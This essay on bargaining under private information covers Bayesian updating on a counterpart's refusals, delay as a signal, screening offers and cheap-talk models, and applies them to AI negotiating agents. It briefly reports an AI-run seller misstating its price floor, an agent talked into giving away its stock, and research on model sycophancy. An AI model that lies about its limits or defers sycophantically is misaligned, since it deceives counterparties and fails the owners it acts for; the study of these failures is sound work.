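# When a counterpart's insistence is informative: rational updating versus social deference in bargaining

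## Private limits, firm demands and the two reasons to concede

Bargaining is how parties who would all gain from a deal, but want different terms, try to agree on one. Each side usually knows its own limit and has to guess the other's, and much of that guess rests on how firmly the other side holds out. Suppose two sellers each ask 85 for the same model of used camera. Both answer an offer of 60 with "I can't go lower", and both get 85. One seller had a dealer ready to pay 80 and would have sold to the dealer rather than take 60. The other seller's dealer had offered only 40, so 60 would have been a good sale.

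The two transcripts contain the same words in the same order. Learning about the dealers would not settle which buyer reasoned well, because the buyers did not know about them either. The buyer who paid the bluffer may have had excellent grounds for believing in the limit (perhaps most people selling that camera that week had offers near 80), while the buyer who paid the honest seller may simply have disliked the seller's tone and wanted the conversation to end. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) judge whether a language model's change of answer is warranted by the support available at the time, since good evidence is sometimes misleading and a groundless assertion is sometimes correct. The same standard applies to a buyer's decision to concede.

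A buyer can concede for two reasons. The buyer may have updated their belief because something in the exchange was evidence of a real limit, or may have yielded to the seller's manner or pressure without a matching change in the evidence, which is deference. To tell which happened, an observer needs to know what the buyer believed beforehand, how likely the buyer thought an honest seller and a bluffer each were to give that answer, and how much the buyer wanted the camera. The transcript may not contain any of this information.

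### Limits and what lies behind them

A party's reservation value is the worst terms it would accept rather than walk away, such as a seller's lowest price or a buyer's highest. It usually follows from the outside option, which is what the party gets if this negotiation fails. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) illustrate this with a kilogram of rice in *Used Car Salesbots?*, a study of language models that haggle with one another. The buyer can get the rice on the open market for $2.00 and so will not pay more, while the seller can sell it there for $1.00 and so will not take less. Any price in between leaves both better off than the market does, and negotiators call this range the zone of possible agreement. If the seller's limit is above the buyer's, the zone is empty and the right outcome is no deal.

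Inside the zone the two sides have a dollar to divide. The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the price that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, which for the rice is $1.50, an even split. But the two sides don't have to settle there. At $1.90 the seller gets 90 cents of the dollar, and the buyer still has reason to accept because he gains the other 10 cents.

A negotiator's reservation value can differ from the value of their outside option. A shop assistant under orders never to sell below 80 has a reservation value of 80 whatever the next customer would pay. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list the two separately in their formal description of a negotiating party, along with its urgency and its general stance, which may be conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. The other side observes only prices and messages.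 A seller who sticks at 85 may have a high reservation value, plenty of time or an aggressive temperament, and these do not all call for the same reply.

Private information, which one party knows and the other does not, gives people a motive to misstate their limits. A buyer who believes that the rice seller's floor is $1.80 will not hold out for $1.50. Miceli-Barone and colleagues report a simulated bargain in which a seller run by Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic AI model, named a floor about a dollar above its real one. Private limits can also prevent worthwhile deals. Miceli-Barone and colleagues cite a 1983 theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite, which shows that when both limits are private, no procedure can in general guarantee every worthwhile trade if it must be voluntary and give the parties no reason to lie.

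### When giving way is the better bet

A buyer values a camera at 100. The seller's cost (here, the seller's reservation value) is 80 with probability 0.3 and 40 with probability 0.7. The buyer knows these probabilities but not the seller's actual cost. The buyer can pay 85, which any seller accepts, or make a final offer of 60, which only a low-cost seller accepts. If the seller refuses the final offer, there is no deal and both sides gain nothing.

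| | Seller's cost is 80 | Seller's cost is 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays 85 | buyer gains 15, seller gains 5 | buyer gains 15, seller gains 45 |
| Buyer makes a final offer of 60 | no deal, both gain 0 | buyer gains 40, seller gains 20 |

Conceding is worth 15 for certain. Holding is worth 40 times the probability that the cost is low, which before the seller has said anything comes to 40 × 0.7 = 28. At the outset, then, the buyer should hold. Write p for the probability that the cost is high. Conceding is at least as good as holding when

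15 ≥ 40 × (1 − p), that is, when p ≥ 1 − 15/40 = 0.625.

The buyer should pay 85 only if high cost is at least 62.5% likely, and at exactly that figure the two moves are equally good. The threshold is above one half because paying 85 to a low-cost seller forgoes 25 (a gain of 15 instead of 40), while making the final offer to a high-cost seller forgoes only 15. The right-hand column also shows why a low-cost seller has a reason to claim a high limit, since persuading the buyer to pay 85 instead of 60 is worth 25 to that seller.

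The 62.5% threshold depends on this buyer's payoffs. Someone who values the camera at 200 gains 115 by paying 85 and 140 by holding out successfully, so the threshold drops to about 18%. That buyer should pay 85 straight away, even if the seller has said nothing, because the seller's cost is already 30% likely to be high. A better outside option raises the threshold. If the original buyer can get an identical camera elsewhere for 90, a failed final offer still leaves a gain of 10, and the threshold becomes about 83%. Three buyers could therefore hold the same belief about the seller, hear the same sentence and rightly do different things. An observer needs to know a buyer's stakes to infer the buyer's belief from a concession.

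The example is crude in two ways. It allows only two prices, though offers between 60 and 80 would not help this buyer anyway, because they would pay a low-cost seller more without persuading a high-cost one to sell. It also assumes that an offer called "final" really is final. A buyer who could come back with 85 after a refusal would risk much less by trying 60 first.

### How far a signal should move the buyer

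To get from 30% to 62.5% the buyer needs evidence, and Bayes' rule says how much. The rule is simplest in odds. The odds on a hypothesis after seeing some evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. For the camera:

odds on high cost after the signal = odds before × (probability of the signal from a high-cost seller ÷ probability of the signal from a low-cost seller).

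The odds that the seller has high costs start at 3 to 7. If high-cost sellers are twice as likely as low-cost ones to say "I can't go lower", the odds become 6 to 7, a probability of about 46%, and the buyer should still hold firm. If they are four times as likely to say it, the odds become 12 to 7, or about 63%, and conceding is only slightly better than holding firm. The break-even likelihood ratio is 35/9, or about 3.89. If both kinds of seller say it equally often, the probability stays at 30%.

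A buyer who values the camera at 100 and has nowhere else to buy one may start out thinking there is a 30% chance that the seller has a real limit. If that buyer pays 85 after hearing the sentence, the buyer is implicitly assuming that sellers with a real limit are about four times as likely to say it as sellers without one. That may be true in some markets, but it is false in a street market where every seller says it to every buyer.

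A buyer can fall short of the rule in two ways. One is credulity, which is believing in the limit more strongly than the ratio allows. The other is pure deference, which is giving way without believing in the limit at all. The credulous buyer and the deferential buyer both pay 85, so telling them apart takes controlled comparisons rather than a single transcript.

### An offer, a claim and a tone

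So far "I can't go lower" has counted as a single signal. In practice, insistence (repeating or holding a demand after the other side has refused it) has three parts. The first is an unchanged offer, such as a price that is still 85. The second is a factual claim about a limit, which may be true or false. The third is tone, which is the manner of the message (warm, angry, urgent, final) apart from the offer and the facts in it.

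An exchange in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) shows how loosely a bargainer's tone, factual claims and offers can be connected. Anthropic had its Claude models trade real belongings on behalf of its employees, and one employee asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. The agent advertised for a bicycle as the cowboy's last hope and mentioned that it had up to $100 to spend. Another agent suggested around $75 for an old folding bike, the cowboy offered $55, and they closed at $65, each having moved about $10. The desperation came from the employee's instruction about style, so a seller could not infer from it how badly the buyer needed a bike. The remark about $100 was a factual claim that bore directly on what the buyer could pay, and disclosing it to a seller was rash. Miceli-Barone and colleagues describe the reverse combination, an agent trained to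 maximise its profit whose messages stayed bland and pleasant while its prices went past what the other side could accept.

The offer, the claims supporting it and the tone can vary separately, so each needs its own likelihood ratio. A low-cost seller who refuses 60 gives up a profitable sale, while a high-cost seller gives up nothing, so holding firm on an offer can be informative. A claim that a dealer has bid 80 is good evidence if the buyer can phone the dealer to check. If the buyer cannot, and the seller loses nothing by lying, the claim is cheap talk, which persuades only under special conditions. Tone is evidence about cost only if sellers with real limits tend to sound different from sellers without them, and a bluffer can copy a tone without giving anything up.

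The buyer also cannot multiply the ratios together as if the parts were independent. A bluffer who has said "I can't go lower" twice will probably say it a third time, so the third statement barely shifts the odds.

### Why it matters for agents that buy and sell

Language models are known to be sycophantic, meaning that they go along too readily with what a user seems to believe or want. Shapira and colleagues argue that, on factual questions, this happens when a model gives the user's assertion more weight than the evidence behind it deserves. A negotiating model with that habit would treat "I can't go lower" as stronger evidence than it is. Correcting the habit is difficult because, among the models Shapira and colleagues tested, those that gave way less to users also paid less attention to reliable sources. *BASIL* (2025), which proposes a Bayesian way of measuring sycophancy, identifies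 separating sycophantic shifts from rational ones as a central difficulty in studying it.

These models already trade for people. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) analyse AI agents as market participants that search, negotiate and transact for their owners. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reports that agents are negotiating supplier contracts. In *Agentic AI*, Mousicos (2026) takes the success of Muse, Meta's personal agent, as a sign that consumers want agents to make purchases. Some agents are easy to persuade. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that journalists in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom persuaded one to give away its entire stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish.

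Most bad concessions will be harder to notice than that. In the version of Project Deal that counted, agents for 69 employees made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without checking back with their owners. Anthropic also ran versions in which some employees had a weaker model. In one of those, the weaker model sold a broken folding bike for $38, while in another run the stronger model sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65. Yet employees rated the two models' deals almost equally fair, with averages of 4.06 and 4.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Someone who sees only the final price is unlikely to notice that an agent gave way for no good reason.

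Making agents stubborn doesn't solve the problem either. 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic has been weighing how wary an agent should be of an AI counterpart, and wants its agents to be sceptical but not excessively suspicious. In the camera example, if every seller insists, an agent that always believes them earns its owner 15 each time. An agent that never believes them and always makes a final offer of 60 earns 28 on average, but it loses three sales in ten, all of which would have left both sides better off at 85. An agent that could tell real limits from bluffs would earn 32.5 on average.

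## What a refusal to move reveals about a counterpart's limit

Only a low-cost seller risks losing a profitable sale by refusing 60 for the camera, so sellers with a real limit above 60 have more reason to refuse. A refusal is evidence of such a limit to the extent that sellers who have one actually refuse more often than those who don't.

### Counting refusals

Suppose the buyer can offer 60 in several early rounds before having to choose between paying 85 and making 60 a final offer. High-cost sellers always refuse 60. Low-cost sellers would accept 60 if they knew it was final, but in each early round they refuse it half the time because they hope for more. Each refusal therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2, which doubles the odds that the seller's cost is high. Starting from odds of 3/7, the odds after n refusals are (3/7) × 2ⁿ.

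| Refusals so far | Odds on high cost | Probability of high cost | Buyer's expected gain from a final offer of 60 | Buyer's gain from paying 85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 to 7 | 0.30 | 28.0 | 15 |
| 1 | 6 to 7 | 0.46 | 21.5 | 15 |
| 2 | 12 to 7 | 0.63 | 14.7 | 15 |
| 3 | 24 to 7 | 0.77 | 9.0 | 15 |

The buyer should hold out after one refusal and pay 85 after two, when the probability has just passed the break-even figure of 0.625. Paying after the second refusal assumes that the buyer has to choose then. If another early round is available, there is still an 18% chance that the seller has low costs and would accept in that round, which would save the buyer 25. One more try is therefore worth about 4.6, and the buyer should make it unless it would cost more than that.

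The assumed refusal rate of one half is a bigger worry. Suppose low-cost sellers find out that this buyer pays 85 after two refusals. Each of them can take 60 now and gain 20, or refuse twice and gain 45. If they lose nothing by refusing, they will all refuse, the likelihood ratio will fall to 1, and the buyer will learn nothing from any number of refusals. Refusals stay informative only if low-cost sellers lose more by holding out than high-cost sellers do.

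### Why waiting costs a bluffer more

Peter Cramton's *Strategic Delay in Bargaining with Two-Sided Uncertainty* (1992) explains how delay can make a refusal to move informative. A seller who expects a large gain from the sale loses much more by postponing it than a seller who expects a small one.

Say that a gain loses value at a rate r for each day of waiting. To a seller with cost s, a sale at price p after t days is worth e^(−rt) × (p − s) today. To leave that seller equally well off, each extra day of waiting must raise the price by

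dp/dt = r × (p − s).

At a price of 85 and a rate of 1% a day, a seller with a cost of 40 needs another 0.45 for each day of waiting. A seller with a cost of 80 needs only 0.05. Economists call the general form of this the single-crossing condition: at any price and date, the compensation that a seller needs for waiting falls as the seller's cost rises, or

∂/∂s [r × (p − s)] = −r < 0.

The single-crossing condition gets its name from a graph of prices against dates. Each curve on the graph joins the combinations of price and date that one seller finds equally good. Wherever the curves of two sellers meet, the low-cost seller's is steeper, so they can meet only once. In equilibrium (where nobody can do better by changing strategy alone, given what they believe), a seller with more to gain therefore never settles later than a seller with less to gain.

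The same arithmetic shows how long a wait has to be before it is convincing. A low-cost seller who can have 60 today won't wait t days for 85 if the discounted profit, 45 × e^(−rt), is less than the 20 available now. At a discount rate of 1% a day, that takes about 81 days. A high-cost seller would still wait, since the alternative is no sale. At this rate, a week of holding out is poor evidence of a high cost, because a low-cost seller who expected 85 at the end of the week would wait that long too. After 81 days, the seller has lost more than half the value of the deal, and so has the buyer if both discount at the same rate.

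This inference works only if delay costs the two sellers different amounts. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000), a survey of the field, describes a model by Motty Perry in which each round costs a bargainer a fixed sum whatever their valuation, and delay signals nothing. In the camera example, a fixed cost could even reverse the inference. If every seller pays 2 a day to keep a market stall open, a high-cost seller, who gains only 5 from a sale at 85, will give up within three days. A low-cost seller gains 25 more at 85 than at 60 and could reasonably hold out for twelve. A buyer who saw a seller refuse for a week would have good reason to suspect a low-cost seller who was bluffing.

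### Offers that sort sellers

A buyer can also exploit the fact that delay hurts some sellers more than others, by starting with a low offer and raising it step by step. This is screening, in which the uninformed side makes offers that different types of counterpart answer differently. Cramton (1984), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, and the later survey both prove that such offers sort counterparts in a definite order. Their proofs have a seller making offers to a buyer, but the argument is the same with the roles exchanged. If a seller with a given cost is willing to refuse an offer, a seller with a higher cost could follow the same plan and lose less from the delay, so the higher-cost seller refuses too. Each offer therefore has a cutoff cost, below which sellers accept and above which they refuse, so after a refusal the buyer can rule out costs below the cutoff.

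The cost above which a seller will refuse an offer is usually lower than the offer. A seller with a cost of 55 may refuse 60, despite the gain of 5, because a better offer is likely to follow. The buyer therefore can't conclude from the refusal that the seller's cost is above 60.

Ausubel and colleagues solve a case with two types exactly, and their solution can be applied to the camera. Suppose only the buyer makes offers, each round of delay reduces everyone's gains by 10%, and the buyer cannot credibly threaten to walk away. The last offer must then be 80, the least a high-cost seller will accept. A low-cost seller would gain 40 from that offer, which is worth 36 one round earlier and 32.4 two rounds earlier, so the buyer offers 72.40, then 76, then 80.

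| Buyer's offer | Sellers who accept, out of 100 | Probability of high cost if the seller refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 72.40 | 55 low-cost | 0.67 |
| 76 | 15 low-cost | 1.00 |
| 80 | 30 high-cost | none refuse |

About 21% of low-cost sellers refuse the opening offer. Unlike the one half in the earlier example, this rate follows from solving the model, because it is the rate at which the buyer's next offer is still worth making. One refusal raises the buyer's probability that the seller has high costs from 0.30 to 0.67, and a second makes the buyer certain of it.

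The buyer earns about 23.3 on average this way, less than the 28 from an offer of 60 that the seller believes is final. Low-cost sellers hold out for more because they know better offers are coming. Faster rounds leave the buyer worse off. If a round costs only 1%, the offers become roughly 79.2, 79.6 and 80, and the buyer's average gain drops to 20.3. The opening refusal still moves the buyer's estimate to 0.67, but the buyer can hardly profit from that information. Ronald Coase predicted this effect in 1972 for a monopolist selling durable goods, and it is now called the Coase conjecture. It holds that a party that makes frequent offers and cannot commit to stopping loses most of its bargaining power.

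All of this assumes that the buyer knows what the camera is worth to them. Often the seller knows more about its condition, and then a refusal is evidence about the goods as well as about the limit. *Bargaining under asymmetric information* (Samuelson, 1984) worked out which trades can still take place in that situation, as did Roger Myerson a year later. Suppose a used item is worth between 0 and 100 to its owner, with all amounts equally likely, and one and a half times as much to the buyer. If the buyer offers 60, only owners who value the item below 60 accept. Their items are worth 30 to them on average and 45 to the buyer, who therefore overpays by 15 on average. The buyer also loses on average at every other price, so no trade takes place even though the buyer always values the item more than the owner does. A refusal in such a market should raise the buyer's valuation, which can justify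 a higher offer even if the buyer ignores the seller's limit.

### Silence and counteroffers

In *Strategic Delay in Bargaining* (Admati and Perry, 1987), bargainers choose how long to wait between offers as well as whether to accept or refuse. The survey describes a seller who doesn't know whether the buyer's valuation of the good is high or modest. If a high valuation is likely enough, the seller opens with a price suited to a high-valuation buyer, who accepts at once. A buyer with a modest valuation refuses, breaks off contact for a fixed time, and returns with the offer that would have been right if the seller had known this valuation from the start. The delay is just long enough that a high-valuation buyer would not want to imitate it, and Admati and Perry show that it doesn't disappear when offers can follow each other quickly.

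Ausubel and colleagues point out an awkward feature of this result: as soon as the buyer goes silent, the seller knows which type of buyer this is, and both would be better off settling immediately. Only the buyer's commitment to hear no offers prevents this. If the seller could reach the buyer early with a better price, eager buyers would go silent too, and the seller would learn nothing from the silence.

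In 1992, Cramton extended the idea to bargaining in which each side is unsure of the other's valuation. Both begin by waiting, and each grows more pessimistic as the silence lasts, because a counterpart with a lot to gain would have made an offer by now. The one with more to gain eventually makes an offer, and the other either accepts it or waits again before making a counteroffer. If a deal is possible, they reach it after at most two offers. In *Sequential bargaining under asymmetric information* (Grossman and Perry, 1986), a buyer's reply to the seller's offer is evidence of how much the buyer has to gain, and buyers with less to gain are in a stronger position. Those with large gains accept, those with moderate gains make a counteroffer that the seller accepts, and those with small gains make an offer the seller is bound to reject, after which the process repeats.

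These models' general ordering, in which people with more to gain settle sooner, looks safer to rely on than any particular price or waiting time. Cramton calls his equilibrium one of a continuum, and Ausubel and colleagues note that the solution in Grossman and Perry ceases to exist when the parties are patient enough. Pei (2023) concludes in *Lecture 7*, a set of Northwestern University course slides, that this literature gives either no robust prediction or one that depends on special assumptions, such as who may make offers and when.

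Some historical evidence supports the ordering. Ambrus, Chaney and Salitskiy (2018), in *Pirates of the Mediterranean*, studied thousands of captives whom negotiators ransomed from Barbary pirates between 1575 and 1692. Delays lowered the ransoms, and much of the effect came from what the delays signalled. The evidence from strikes is mixed. In theory, a firm that can't afford a raise will sit through a strike to prove it, and the union will then settle for less. Ausubel and colleagues cite a documentary about the 1984 talks at GM Canada, in which a union leader conceded that a month of strike might prove the company had nothing more to give, "but not after five days". Of the two wage studies they report, one found that American wage settlements fell by 3% per 100 days of strike, and the other found no significant relationship. One possible reason is that a strike may cost a firm little until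 its inventories run out, in which case the early weeks prove little.

Language models do not fit the theory well. In all five models that Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested, the side that knew both limits took only 28% to 42% of the available gains, although the theory predicts that the better-informed side should take most of them. That side tended to concede towards the ambitious demands of the side that knew less. The game is not a close test of the theory of delay, because both sides made offers simultaneously for up to six rounds and waiting carried no penalty until the last. The result still suggests that anyone interpreting a language model's refusals should measure how often that model refuses under each kind of limit, rather than assume the equilibrium rates.

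### When refusals are weaker evidence

The sequence 0.30, 0.46, 0.63, 0.77 holds only if low-cost sellers decide afresh in each round. Suppose instead that half of low-cost sellers stubbornly refuse every early offer, while the other half accept the first offer of 60. The first refusal still has a likelihood ratio of 2 and still moves the buyer to 0.46. After that, every remaining low-cost seller is stubborn, so the second and third refusals have a ratio of 1 and the probability stays at 0.46. A buyer who keeps doubling the odds will pay 85 after the second refusal, when a final offer of 60 would have been worth 21.5. The buyer cannot distinguish this market from the original one using data on first refusals alone, and needs to know how often low-cost sellers who have refused once refuse again.

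A seller's patience also weakens the evidence. A low-cost seller who is in no hurry loses little by refusing, and so refuses more often. If such a seller refuses 90% of the time instead of 50%, each refusal has a likelihood ratio of only 1.11, and the buyer needs thirteen refusals instead of two to pass 0.625. Cramton found the same tendency in his 1984 model, where sellers who lose little from delay reveal less in each round. *One‐sided uncertainty and delay in reputational bargaining* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 2015) studies a bargainer whose patience is uncertain. If the buyer doesn't know how patient the seller is, a long refusal could point to a high limit, to patience or to both. The seller might also be an obstinate type, who never departs from a demand, whatever the camera cost.

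How much a buyer can infer from a refusal also depends on whether the seller believes the talks are about to end, even if that belief is wrong. In the running example, a low-cost seller accepts 60 if sure the offer is final, and otherwise refuses it half the time. A refusal by a seller who was sure the offer was final would therefore prove high cost. If the seller knew that more rounds were coming, the same refusal would raise the buyer's probability of high cost only to 0.46. If the buyer thinks the two cases are equally likely, low-cost sellers refuse a quarter of the time on average, so the likelihood ratio is 4 and the probability rises to 0.63.

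Cramton gives an example in which a known deadline makes sellers reveal their costs sooner. Sellers' costs range from 0 to 1, buyers' valuations range from 0.5 to 1.5, and a gain loses a quarter of its value each round. With no deadline, only sellers with costs up to 0.52 reveal them through their first offer. The rest ask for more than any buyer would pay, and some don't reveal their costs until the fifth round. When sellers can make only two offers, they all reveal their costs with the first, because they have less to gain from deceiving buyers early on.

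The buyer's own behaviour can produce refusals too. Imagine a buyer who offers 60, then 65, then 70. A low-cost seller who has watched the offer rise twice will expect another rise and has good reason to refuse 70, whatever the camera cost. If the buyer then treats this refusal as further proof of a high limit and goes to 75, the seller has even more reason to wait. Cramton excludes this spiral from his 1992 model by assuming that nobody can revise an offer until the other side has answered it with one of their own. He justifies the assumption by noting that a seller who cuts the price unprompted may look weak and so make the buyer more demanding. A buyer who has already made concessions should use a likelihood ratio that takes them into account:

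probability that a high-cost seller refuses after those concessions ÷ probability that a low-cost seller refuses after the same concessions.

A buyer who keeps raising the offer will be too sure of the seller's limit if they judge refusals by how often sellers refuse fixed offers, because a low-cost seller may refuse only to wait for the next increase. One remedy is to hold the offer steady for a while, which gives such a seller less reason to refuse.

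Wickelgren's *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining* shows that a seller can end up worse off for being able to break off and sell elsewhere. A buyer with a low valuation cannot prove it by waiting if the seller may leave in the meantime, so the seller finds it harder to tell such a buyer from an eager one who is stalling.

### Believing in a limit and meeting it

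After two refusals, the buyer who values the camera at 100 pays 85, but a buyer who values it at 70 should leave. This second buyer can make a final offer of 60, or leave now and buy a similar camera for 66 from a shop that is about to close. Leaving is worth 4. Staying is worth 10 times the probability that the seller's cost is low, which comes to 7.0 at the start, 5.4 after one refusal and 3.7 after two.

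Both buyers have updated correctly, from 0.30 to 0.63, on the same evidence. In Cramton's 1992 model, learning can also lead a party to leave. When the seller values the good more than the buyer does, neither ever makes an offer. As the silence continues, the largest gain either could still hope for shrinks, until one of them concludes that no deal is possible and ends the talks.

The buyer who values the camera at 70 would lose 15 by paying 85. Better evidence that the seller's cost is 80 would only strengthen the case for leaving.

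## When words that cost nothing can be believed

Saying "I can't go lower" doesn't risk the sale the way refusing 60 does, because the seller can still accept the 60 a minute later. It is cheap talk, which Farrell and Rabin define in *Cheap Talk* (1996) as costless, non-binding and unverifiable.

Farrell and Rabin think a sensible buyer should take some such messages seriously. Words don't change anyone's payoff directly, but the listener's response to them does, so a speaker who would suffer if the listener got the facts wrong has a good reason to be truthful.

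### Speakers who want to exaggerate a little

Farrell and Rabin imagine a company, Rayco, that has to give a new employee, Sally, either a demanding job or an easy one. Only Sally knows how able she is. If an able Sally would be bored in the easy job and a less able Sally would be miserable in the demanding one, she will tell Rayco the truth, and Rayco can believe her. But if the demanding job pays better and Rayco can't easily monitor her work, Sally wants that job whatever her ability, so Rayco learns nothing from her claim to be able.

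A listener can judge whether to believe a message by asking whether the speaker would want it believed if it were true but not if it were false. Farrell and Rabin call a message that meets this test self-signalling.

Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) analyzes the case between these extremes, in which a speaker wants to exaggerate but only up to a point. Suppose Sally's ability is a number from 0 to 100, with all values equally likely, and she would like Rayco to think it is 10 points higher than it is. She doesn't want to seem much better than that, because she would end up with work she couldn't do. Rayco can't rely on a precise claim from her. If Rayco took her at her word, she would say 50 when her ability was 40, and if Rayco learned to subtract 10, she would say 60.

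Vague claims are easier to believe. If Sally can say only "below 30" or "above 30", Rayco will take these to mean 15 and 65 on average. A Sally with an ability of 25 would like to pass for 35. She could exaggerate only by saying "above 30", but 65 is further from 35 than 15 is, so she truthfully says "below 30". A Sally with an ability of 35 would like to pass for 45, which is closer to 65 than to 15, so she truthfully says "above 30".

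The dividing line has to be the ability at which Sally doesn't mind which message she sends. If she wants to seem b points better than she is, the line a must satisfy

a + b = ½ × [a/2 + (a + 100)/2], which gives a = 50 − 2b.

With b = 10, the line is at 30. Once b reaches 25, the line has fallen to zero and no message is informative. If b is below about 8.3, three messages can work instead of two. Crawford and Sobel proved that, under standard assumptions, the speaker in equilibrium always reveals only which interval the truth lies in. How much detail the speaker can reveal at most depends on how closely the two sides' interests agree.

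### Why free insistence tells a buyer nothing

A camera seller's interests aren't even this closely aligned with the buyer's. Getting 85 instead of a final offer of 60 is worth 25 to a low-cost seller and 5 to a high-cost one, so both want the buyer to believe the cost is high.

Suppose that every high-cost seller says "I can't go lower", and that a proportion x of low-cost sellers say it too. This proportion is the bluff rate. After hearing the claim, the buyer's probability that the seller's cost is high should be

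p = 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7x).

The buyer should pay 85 only if p is at least 0.625, which requires x to be no more than 9/35, or about 26%.

| Low-cost sellers who bluff | Likelihood ratio of the claim | Probability of high cost after the claim | Better reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 0.81 | pay 85 |
| 26% | 3.9 | 0.625 | either |
| 50% | 2 | 0.46 | offer 60 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.30 | offer 60 |

At a bluff rate of 10%, buyers would gain by believing the claim, but that rate would not last. Once buyers pay 85 on hearing the claim, every low-cost seller has a reason to make it. The bluff rate then rises above 26%, and buyers do better to ignore the claim.

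This is easy to prove for the camera. Let q₁ be the probability that the buyer pays 85 after "I can't go lower", and q₀ the probability after any other message. A seller who faces a probability q expects to gain

- 20 + 25q with a cost of 40, and
- 5q with a cost of 80.

Both amounts rise with q, so if q₁ were higher than q₀, every seller would make the claim. The likelihood ratio would then be 1, the probability of high cost would stay at 0.30, and the buyer would hold out. That would make q₁ zero, contradicting the assumption that it was higher than q₀. The same argument rules out any other message that makes the buyer more likely to pay. The buyer also cannot pay with the same positive probability after every message. The probabilities of high cost after the different messages must average to 0.30, so at least one message leaves that probability at 0.30 or below, where holding out is better.

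A babbling equilibrium is an outcome in which messages carry no information. Farrell and Rabin point out that one always exists, even when Sally and Rayco would both gain from talking. If Rayco ignores whatever Sally says, she may as well make random noises, and then Rayco is right to ignore them. They consider that outcome absurd in this case, because two people who share a language and have no reason to lie will understand each other. The camera buyer understands the seller's claim too, but every seller has a reason to make it.

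The proof shows only that free insistence can't change what the buyer does. Such insistence could still affect the buyer's beliefs. If half of low-cost sellers bluffed, the claim would raise the buyer's probability that the seller has high costs from 0.30 to 0.46. The buyer would still offer 60, so no seller would have a reason to behave differently.

The result applies well beyond the camera example. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov (2025), in *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, apply the same reasoning to groups that must choose between peace and conflict. Every sender, well-meaning or not, wants the other side to cooperate, so free reassurances are uninformative. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser (2026), in *Cheap Talk in Bilateral Trade*, prove a version for a buyer and a seller who can exchange any finite number of messages about a single good before the seller posts a price. Whatever they say, both get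 the payoffs they would have had in an equilibrium with uninformative messages.

Their numerical example shows what the two sides lose. A buyer values a good at 100 with probability 0.05, at 50 with probability 0.30 and at 10 with probability 0.65. The seller's cost is 40 with probability 0.4 and otherwise zero. Without talk, the seller's best price is 50 whatever the cost, so the seller never sells to a buyer who values the good at 10. The buyer could suggest a code in which "B" means a value of 50 and "A" means either 100 or 10. The seller would charge 50 after hearing "B". After hearing "A", the seller would charge 100 if the cost were 40, and 10 if it were zero.

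If buyers followed the code, the seller's average profit would rise from 11.90 to 15.60 and the buyer's average gain from 2.50 to 2.70. But a buyer with a value of 50 gains nothing by saying "B" and would gain 24 on average by saying "A". The seller expects this and ignores the code, so neither side gets the improvement.

### Risking the deal for a better price

*Cheap talk can matter in bargaining* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) shows how words that have no direct effect on payoffs can carry information about a party's limit. In its game, a buyer and a seller, each with a private valuation, simultaneously announce whether they are "keen" or "not keen" to trade. They then submit sealed bids, and trade if the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's. A party who says "not keen" can expect a better price from a keen counterpart, but if both say it, the talks end without a deal.

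That risk leads people with different stakes to send different messages. A seller with a low cost has a large gain to lose if the talks fail, so they say "keen" and accept a worse price. A seller with a higher cost has less to lose and says "not keen". Among buyers, those with high valuations say "keen" and those with lower valuations say "not keen". Each side has a cut-off type who finds the two messages equally attractive.

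The camera market can be changed to work in a similar way. Suppose sellers answer enquiries before buyers decide whether to visit, and a visit costs a buyer 2. Forty per cent of buyers value the camera at 100 and the rest at 75, but sellers can't tell them apart. If a seller says "keen", all buyers visit and make a final offer of 60. If the seller says "not keen", only buyers who value the camera at 100 visit, and they pay 85. The others stay at home because they expect a "not keen" seller to refuse any price they would pay.

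| | Says "keen" | Says "not keen" |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's cost is 40 | certain sale at 60, gains 20 | 40% chance of a sale at 85, gains 18 on average |
| Seller's cost is 80 | refuses 60, gains 0 | 40% chance of a sale at 85, gains 2 on average |

Both kinds of seller now prefer to tell the truth, although lying is still free. For a seller with cost s, "keen" is the better message if

60 − s ≥ 0.4 × (85 − s), that is, if s ≤ 43.3.

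The seller at the cut-off has a cost of 43.3. A seller with a cost of 50 would say "not keen", as the high-cost sellers do, so the message is coarse, much like Sally's. The original example had no cut-off because insisting never put the sale at risk. The buyer was already there, and a low-cost seller whose bluff failed could still take 60.

Low-cost sellers will admit to being keen only under two conditions. First, enough buyers must stay away from sellers who say "not keen". If more than 44% of buyers valued the camera at 100, a low-cost seller would gain more than 20 on average by saying "not keen", and buyers could no longer rely on what sellers say. Second, buyers' final offer to a seller who admits to being keen must be at least 58. If buyers cut that offer from 60 to 50, admitting it would be worth only 10, and low-cost sellers would again pretend.

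The second condition helps explain why Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser reach a negative result and Farrell and Gibbons a positive one. In the first model, one side names a take-it-or-leave-it price after the talking ends, and uses whatever it has learned to push that price as far as it can. In Farrell and Gibbons' game, both sides' bids affect the price, so a party who admits to being keen can keep part of the gain.

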